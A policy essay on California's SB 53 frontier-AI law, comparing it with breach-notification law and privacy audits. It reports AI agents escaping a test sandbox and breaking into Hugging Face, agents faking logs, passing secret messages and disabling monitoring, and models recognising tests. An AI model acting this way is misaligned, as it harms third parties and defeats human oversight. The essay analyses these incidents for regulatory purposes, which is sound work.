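SB 53 names ten topics and leaves the rest to the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that a company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk is unimportant. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scored the law against ten principles, gave it the top mark on none, and concluded that it provides "disclosure of intentions". Some of these principles, such as explaining how a model reasons, have little to do with SB 53's purpose, but the judgement on safety is fair.

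Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, has said that this openness is arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead.

xAI's history gives Ball some support. Suppose that California had written xAI's rule into law in 2025 and required every model to score below 50 per cent on MASK. It would have bound the whole industry to a limit that a model could meet while lying almost half the time under pressure, and to a marking scheme that xAI itself later corrected. Companies might then have trained their models to pass MASK and done little else about honesty. Cybersecurity tests date quickly too. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests, and OpenAI warned that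 even a perfect result on them would not prove the capability it was looking for.

A legislature can require companies to choose numbers without choosing them itself, so legislators would not need expertise in fields such as virology. The law could require a framework to name, for each catastrophic risk, the test, the result that requires action, the action, and the person who decides. xAI's current framework would fail this requirement, and so would OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has detailed tiers of danger but does not tie particular safeguards to them. Google would have had to define what counts as a material increase in performance before it updated Deep Think.

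Requiring minimum contents would not make the limits strict, though. xAI's first SB 53 framework named a test, a result and a consequence, but a rather dishonest model could still meet its limit. Minimum contents make a promise easier to enforce, but someone still has to judge whether the promise is good enough.

The law could also deal with ambiguity simply by adopting the FTC's rule. If reasonable readers could take a commitment in two ways, the developer would have to meet both. OpenAI would then have had to correct its framework before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers would object that hostile readers can find a second meaning in almost anything, so the rule should protect only reasonable readings.

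### Making promises harder to weaken

ARI also complains that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. To address this, a law could require a developer to publish a weaker framework 60 days before it took effect, and to keep the old rules for any model it had already begun to train. This would apply the principle of the Gateway case to models instead of customer data. xAI would have had to announce in May that it was removing its limits, giving critics time to ask why before the change took effect.

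By itself, a limit on weakening promises could backfire. Companies will be less willing to make promises that are hard to withdraw, and Anthropic wrote a thin compliance document even though SB 53 makes revision easy. A company stuck with an outdated rule would also feel more of the pressure Karnofsky described to decide that its model lacks the capability in question. Sometimes the weaker rule is better, as it may be when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. Limits on weakening would work best if the law also set minimum contents for these documents, so that a company could not escape the limits by promising nothing, and let companies correct mistakes quickly.

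Lawmakers could also try to stop companies from keeping two documents by treating every published safety commitment as part of the legal framework. That would have made Anthropic's pause commitment binding while it lasted. It would probably also lead companies to stop publishing voluntary policies, which are often more informative than the legal ones. A milder rule would let a developer keep both documents but require the legal one to list each voluntary commitment the developer did not regard as binding. Readers of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would then have learned that the company did not regard its promise to halt development as binding.

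### Standards written by someone else

Gallagher thinks that auditing companies against their own frameworks will achieve little if the frameworks lack substance, and proposes copying financial accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, so companies are not audited against rules they wrote themselves. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark make a related proposal, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how companies should achieve them.

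Either arrangement would resolve Ball's main worry, since technologists would write the technical rules and could revise them without waiting for a legislature. It would also help with Kaplan's worry. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its competitors had not made the same promise, and a common standard would bind all of them.

The comparison with accounting makes AI seem a little more ready for a standards board than it is. Accountants had practiced bookkeeping for centuries before anyone created such a board, and they can usually agree on what a dollar of revenue is, while AI developers do not agree on how to measure long-range autonomy. Most people who could write a good standard work for the companies or used to, and competing private bodies might win business by being lenient. A new board would also need years to write a full set of rules, and the models would change several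 times in those years.

It could begin with a few questions that have already caused trouble. Developers could agree on how to score a test of honesty, how large an improvement calls for a new evaluation, and how long a model must work alone before it counts as autonomous. Gallagher points out that when OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the last question in February 2026, no independent body existed to settle the dispute before the model shipped.

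## Reporting data breaches and AI safety incidents

OpenAI could call its own safeguard "ambiguous" because a framework describes a company's intentions in words the company chose. Privacy law also requires some disclosures when a specific event occurs. If thieves steal customers' data, the company must tell those customers, whatever its privacy policy promised. SB 53 similarly requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The first serious test came in July 2026, when California officials concluded that the requirement did not apply.

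### What breach notices achieve

California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in July 2003. When an unauthorised person acquires a Californian's unencrypted personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, the company that owns the data must tell that Californian. Encrypted data is generally exempt, which gives companies a reason to encrypt it.

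In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate customers had bought their records. It did not notify people in other states, because only California required it to. After protests, ChoicePoint wrote to roughly 110,000 more people. Other states copied California's law, and by 2018 all fifty had one.

A breach notice can reduce harm in two ways. The person who receives it can freeze their credit or watch their bank statements before a thief uses the data. Companies may also spend more on security to avoid having to notify people, because that means paying for postage and free credit monitoring, and facing lawsuits and bad publicity.

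*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the laws' effect from identity theft complaints that consumers filed with the FTC between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the study could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. It controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent.

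That effect is modest, and an earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. The true effect could be larger. A company with customers across the country may write to all of them once one state requires it, so states without a law got some of the benefit. A notice may also prompt victims to complain to the FTC, which would make the laws look less effective. Complaints are also a rough measure of identity theft, since many victims never complain. And the laws could affect only some identity theft, because company breaches caused at most about 35 per cent of the cases whose cause was known. *More than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) covered 2005 to 2017 and also found a slight reduction.

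The evidence on security spending is similar. In 2007 a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, published interviews with chief security officers, who said that the notification laws had given them more influence inside their companies and encouraged the use of encryption. Security officers have reason to emphasize the importance of security, so these interviews need some discounting. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) used a more objective measure, how up to date companies kept the software on their web servers, and found that the laws improved it only a little.

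Many people ignore breach notices or never hear of the breach. Mayer, Zou, Schaub and colleagues (2021), in *Now I'm a bit angry*, showed 413 people breaches that had exposed their email addresses and other data. The participants had not known about 74 per cent of these breaches. Zou, Mhaidli, McCall and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 people for *I've Got Nothing to Lose* after the credit bureau Equifax lost the records of more than 140 million Americans. Most knew about the breach and its risks, but few had done much to protect themselves.

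A survey of about 2,000 American adults had more encouraging results. In *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, Ablon, Heaton, Lavery and colleagues (2016) found that 62 per cent of those who remembered a recent notice had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. That figure excludes people who forgot their notices, so it is too high for recipients as a whole, but it is still far above the 5 per cent or less who opted out after the bank notices of 2001. A breach notice arrives when something has gone wrong, and it often includes an easy way to respond.

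Only 11 per cent of those who remembered a notice stopped dealing with the company. Companies therefore have little reason to fear losing customers, but they still have to pay for the response and face press coverage. The small gains in security probably come mostly from this expense and publicity, which companies face even if customers ignore the notice. So it matters whether AI developers face anything similar when they report incidents.

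### What California, New York and Illinois count as an incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to a California Assembly analysis, the reporting duty also covers small frontier developers. The report must state whether the incident involved a model used inside the company, so the duty applies even to models that are not on sale.

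The California Legislature also told the office to set up a way for the public to report incidents. Someone harmed by a model that escaped its developer's control could therefore report it even if the developer did not. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the office may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, so federal rules could one day replace part of this system.

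The definition of a critical safety incident has four categories. The table sets each beside what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

| SB 53 category | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
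| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three categories require harm that has already happened, and only the last covers warning signs. The theft of a model counts as an incident only once somebody has been injured, and by then the thief may have had the model for a year.

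New York and Illinois based their laws on California's text, including its approach to incidents, but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York's reports will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services and Illinois's to the state's emergency management agency.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, pointed out that California had limited its reports of hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's original bill also covered potential harm. The bill would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of a model's controls, if the event gave clear evidence of increased risk. The 2026 amendment removed most of this broader coverage and brought New York closer to California.

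The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about what happens after the first report. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, companies that sign the Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also check outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, for incidents.

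### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped, apparently to look for information that would help them on the test, and broke into Hugging Face.

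The attack involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew where it had come from. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

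Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never meant to make companies report every hack. According to KQED, the law did not require a report because it covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

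The first reason fits three of the four categories. The second is weaker than it looks because SB 53 mentions evaluations only in the deception category, where it excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking instead. The evaluator METR later reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If the agents did this to get past OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI's best argument would be that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

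That position is defensible, since breaking into a website that hosts datasets is far less serious than killing 50 people. But hundreds of agents had just escaped, coordinated with each other and attacked a real company without human direction. If they had reached a hospital's computers, the consequences could have been much worse. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before METR's report came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office has not published any reasoning that other developers could use to work out where the threshold lies.

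The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards and that none of these events triggered the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer had no reportable incidents or failed to report some.

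Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the text of the vetoed bill supports him. Like New York's early version, it covered a model acting on its own without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it gave the developer 72 hours to report. A developer could still have argued about how much the risk had increased, but the absence of injuries would not have excused it from reporting.

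If the agents had taken customers' names and unencrypted Social Security numbers, breach notification law would have required Hugging Face to notify those customers. OpenAI, whose agents had broken in, would still not have had to report the incident to California under the office's reading of SB 53.

### Incidents that nobody has discovered

SB 53's reporting deadline, like those in most breach laws, runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its models poorly will therefore discover and report fewer incidents, and will appear safer than one that monitors them well.

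According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six more incidents in September, the first under a new voluntary disclosure scheme. A month later it published another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the newly disclosed incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

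OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these disclosures, which California officials had not required. The disclosures also suggest that legislators defined incidents too narrowly. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack is, because the agents were doing OpenAI's own work. But the state would still have to show that their behavior increased catastrophic risk.

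### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena, which OpenAI received on 30 September. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

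The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and failed to follow its internal policies. The state argues that OpenAI's public assurances about strict controls and constant oversight therefore misled people.

The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and serves much the same purpose in California as the FTC's power over deception does nationally. The public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end a danger to the community. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case indirectly, because courts let plaintiffs use violations of other statutes to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the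 Unfair Competition Law.

These laws suit the state's case better than SB 53 in some ways. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to show that a false statement concerned catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework. A misleading claim about secure testing can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if it concerned neither. Unlike a fine, a nuisance order can require OpenAI to change how it tests models.

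The civil penalties may be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company deceived, which could make the total enormous for a company with more than a billion users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

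The number 80 comes from the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the full set of incidents and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

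In a general response to the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' misbehaviour by publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards, and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

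The gap between 27 and 80 does not prove that OpenAI hid anything serious. The other incidents might be trivial, such as an agent that merely opened a file it should not have, or they might include something worse than the Hugging Face incident. A reporting law is supposed to show which is true, but the state got its figure only by investigating. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### OpenAI asks for a wider law

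On 21 August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

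Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and computing power. OpenAI had made the same point to Governor Newsom in 2025 while arguing for fewer rules. Kimura still thought the protections might be necessary. California could address much of his objection by limiting compulsory monitoring to large developers and asking smaller ones only to report what they find.

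OpenAI's proposal would partly fix the problem of undiscovered incidents. If a developer has to monitor its models, it can't improve its record by failing to look. The state could then punish a company for inadequate monitoring even when nobody could prove what the company had missed.

On 18 September, Newsom asked in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those that large developers had recently reported. The recommendations came out two months later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among them expanded incident reporting, state safety standards and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January,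 has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How many reports are too many?

A wider definition could overwhelm the agency with reports. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to a newsletter post that drew on reporting by Axios (Parekh, 2026). Most of these were presumably minor. If developers sent the state 30,000 such episodes a year and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 15,000 hours, or about nine people working full time, and even the serious episodes would get only a brief review.

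Companies that fear a fine tend to report more than they have to. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to tell a regulator about many kinds of data breach. A few months after it took effect in 2018, Britain's data protection regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and around a third were about breaches that did not need reporting.

Legislators would also have to define "critical safety incident" in terms that people can apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the term may have the same problem as a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of what companies must report. That precedent is discouraging, but a definition for a dozen or so AI developers can be much more specific than the cyberattack law's, which has to work for hospitals, power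 stations and hundreds of thousands of other organisations.

Judging by OpenAI's figures, a middle course seems manageable. If an official spent two working days on each of OpenAI's 80 incidents, the work would take 160 working days, less than a year for one person. A small team could handle similar numbers from several developers and still have time to ask questions.

So California could require a prompt report of a short list of events, whether or not they hurt anyone:

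- an agent gets into another organisation's systems without permission;
- an agent escapes the environment that was supposed to contain it;
- a model disables or deceives the company's monitoring, outside a test designed to see whether it would.

Developers could then count less serious incidents by type in the quarterly summaries they already send, and give details when the state asks. Some disputes would remain, such as whether an agent that reaches a forbidden website has escaped. But officials could settle these by looking at what the agent did, instead of estimating how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe, as the present law requires.

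Aviation shows why events without casualties are worth reporting. American pilots, air traffic controllers and others send around 100,000 reports a year, many of them about near misses, to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA employs specialists to read the reports, and the regulator generally does not fine people for unintentional mistakes that they report promptly. An AI agency would have to offer similar protection, because a developer that expects every report to become evidence in a lawsuit will avoid classifying events as incidents whenever it can. The protection should not cover a company that conceals an incident or continues a test after learning that its models have escaped.

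Confidential reporting may also give companies less reason to prevent incidents. Breach laws seem to improve security partly because a breach is embarrassing and expensive, and a report that only a few officials see is neither. But immediate publication would be dangerous when it could teach others how to repeat an attack. California's breach law is a partial model. A company that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a sample of the notice to the Attorney General, who posts it online. An AI developer could similarly send the state a full report of each serious incident at the start, then publish a short account once it had fixed the weakness. If that had been the rule in 2026, Californians would not have had to wait for a lawsuit to learn about the number 80.

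## Checking whether disclosures are true

Californians learned about OpenAI's 80 incidents because the Attorney General could demand answers. Public officials scrutinize few disclosures that closely, so privacy regulators came to depend on private checkers. Website operators could buy a seal certifying their privacy practices, and the FTC made some companies that had broken their promises hire outside assessors. Both the seal providers and the assessors passed companies they should have failed, and some of the reasons apply to the checks now planned for AI.

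### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, founded in 1997, let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements and paid a fee of up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay both used the seal. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such programmes as an alternative to a general privacy law.

The economist Benjamin Edelman (not the sociologist who wrote *Working Law*) tested whether the seal was a good guide to a site's conduct in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He looked up SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

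| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a rival seal, BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should make a customer more confident only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Edelman calls this adverse selection. Dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe made that easy by relying mainly on what sites said about themselves. It also lost the fee if it refused a site. TRUSTe had reported revoking only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change anything.

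TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and said that two of the four worst sites Edelman had named were no longer in the programme. It also conceded that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". The first objection is fair, because SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's figures therefore show that the seal was a poor sign of general good conduct, but not how many sites broke their privacy policies. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.

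Single cases provide better evidence of broken policies. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet after complaints and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold 7.2 million users' details despite promising not to. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe itself had told the public it rechecked every certified site each year but had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

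BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members look better in the table. But three bad sites are too few to prove much, and the estimate reversed when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Careful checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog. It issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants. Slow checks are less of a problem for AI regulators because they have a dozen or so companies to cover instead of half a million websites.

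### Facebook's assessors

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to carry out the assessments that the FTC's 2012 order required every two years. For the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. During those two years, Facebook learned from a newspaper that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users, but it did not tell the people affected until 2018.

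Facebook chose and paid PwC. The FTC had to approve the choice, but its approval did not make the checks demanding enough. PwC also based its opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. An assessor working this way tests whether the controls listed by the company operate. Facebook's rules had allowed apps to collect data about their users' friends, so PwC could have confirmed that Facebook followed those rules without noticing how dangerous they were.

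PwC did find one relevant weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. It found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether two makers of phones and phone software were following its rules on user data. The public copy of the assessment was redacted at that point, but *The New York Times* reported the finding in 2018.

When the FTC settled with Facebook again in 2019, it changed the terms for assessments. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can also remove an assessor, though Facebook still pays for the work.

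### Illinois's auditors and the White House accord

The AI laws can be put through the same questions.

| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker examines | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | The website | Mostly the site's own account | The public sees only the seal |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Controls that management described | FTC; a redacted copy for the public |
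| Facebook, 2019 order | Facebook; FTC can remove the assessor | Facts the assessor gathers and tests | FTC |
| California, SB 53 | No audit | | |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Public, emergency agency and Attorney General, all with redactions |

A false statement in a Californian transparency report could therefore stand until a whistleblower, a leak or an investigation exposed it. In Illinois, a developer must hire its first auditor by 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming large enough for the law to apply, whichever is later.

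The auditor must be independent, know about the safety of frontier models, and follow generally accepted auditing standards, as Skadden explains. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explain each deviation, and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that publishes no framework.

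These terms are better than Facebook's in 2012, which did not require PwC's accountants to be experts on the product or anyone to publish their reports. But an Illinois developer will still choose and pay its auditor, and decide whether to hire the same firm next year. There is also no profession with a generally accepted way to check whether a company tried hard enough to get bomb-making advice out of its own model, as accountants have for checking a bank balance.

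*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors. The experiment covered polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading above the limit as within it, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

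Illinois could copy most of this cheaply. Its emergency management agency can already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law. If the law were amended, the agency could use such a fee to pay auditors it assigns. The second measurement is harder to copy because two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure smoke again.

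Some developers will have auditors well before 2028. On 29 September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will be in place before those standards are settled. Here too, the companies hire their own auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory that clashes with its auditor could face embarrassment and the White House's displeasure, but it would not be fined.

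### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the fullest outside checks so far of an AI company's published safety claims. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and it has let METR compare parts of them with evidence the public cannot see.

The first of the 2026 reviews, by METR (2026) in May, covered the risk that models might automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded from a staff survey, among other things, that the risk was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but said the report did not support it. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it also had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

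In August Anthropic published its next report, and METR reviewed two sections in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that models pursuing aims their developer did not intend posed a low risk of catastrophe. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

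Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They attributed little of this to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

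For the second section, METR had much more access. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

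METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

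No outsider could have known what the public sentence left out, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the review may or may not have influenced the decision.

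### What Anthropic kept from the public

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

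The reason is plausible. A description of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to its competitors, and a race between them would be bad for safety. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers could not tell the difference. They have to trust METR, which at least saw the evidence and listed what was missing. Readers of the public copy of PwC's 2013 assessment had no such list.

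METR's position is still weaker than an auditor's should be. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

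In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, which bar them from auditing people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also notes that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

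The point about authority seems to me the stronger one.

METR has published sharp criticism despite its social ties, but its access depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, though bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. In October it gave six METR staff company hardware, desks, and almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*; 春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). According to the Japanese report, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. If other developers offered the same terms, outsiders could start to compare companies.

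### What a developer does not know about its own model

A company can find out whether it sells its customers' data by checking its contracts and code. Large companies do lose track of their data. In a 2021 document that later leaked, Facebook engineers warned that they had too little control over how their systems used data to make firm promises about it. But engineers with enough time could trace where the data went.

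Nobody can read a model's abilities or intentions from its code, so developers have to infer them from tests, which can miss things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the developer can honestly report a misleadingly good result.

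How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how good the test is. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test detects that ability with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

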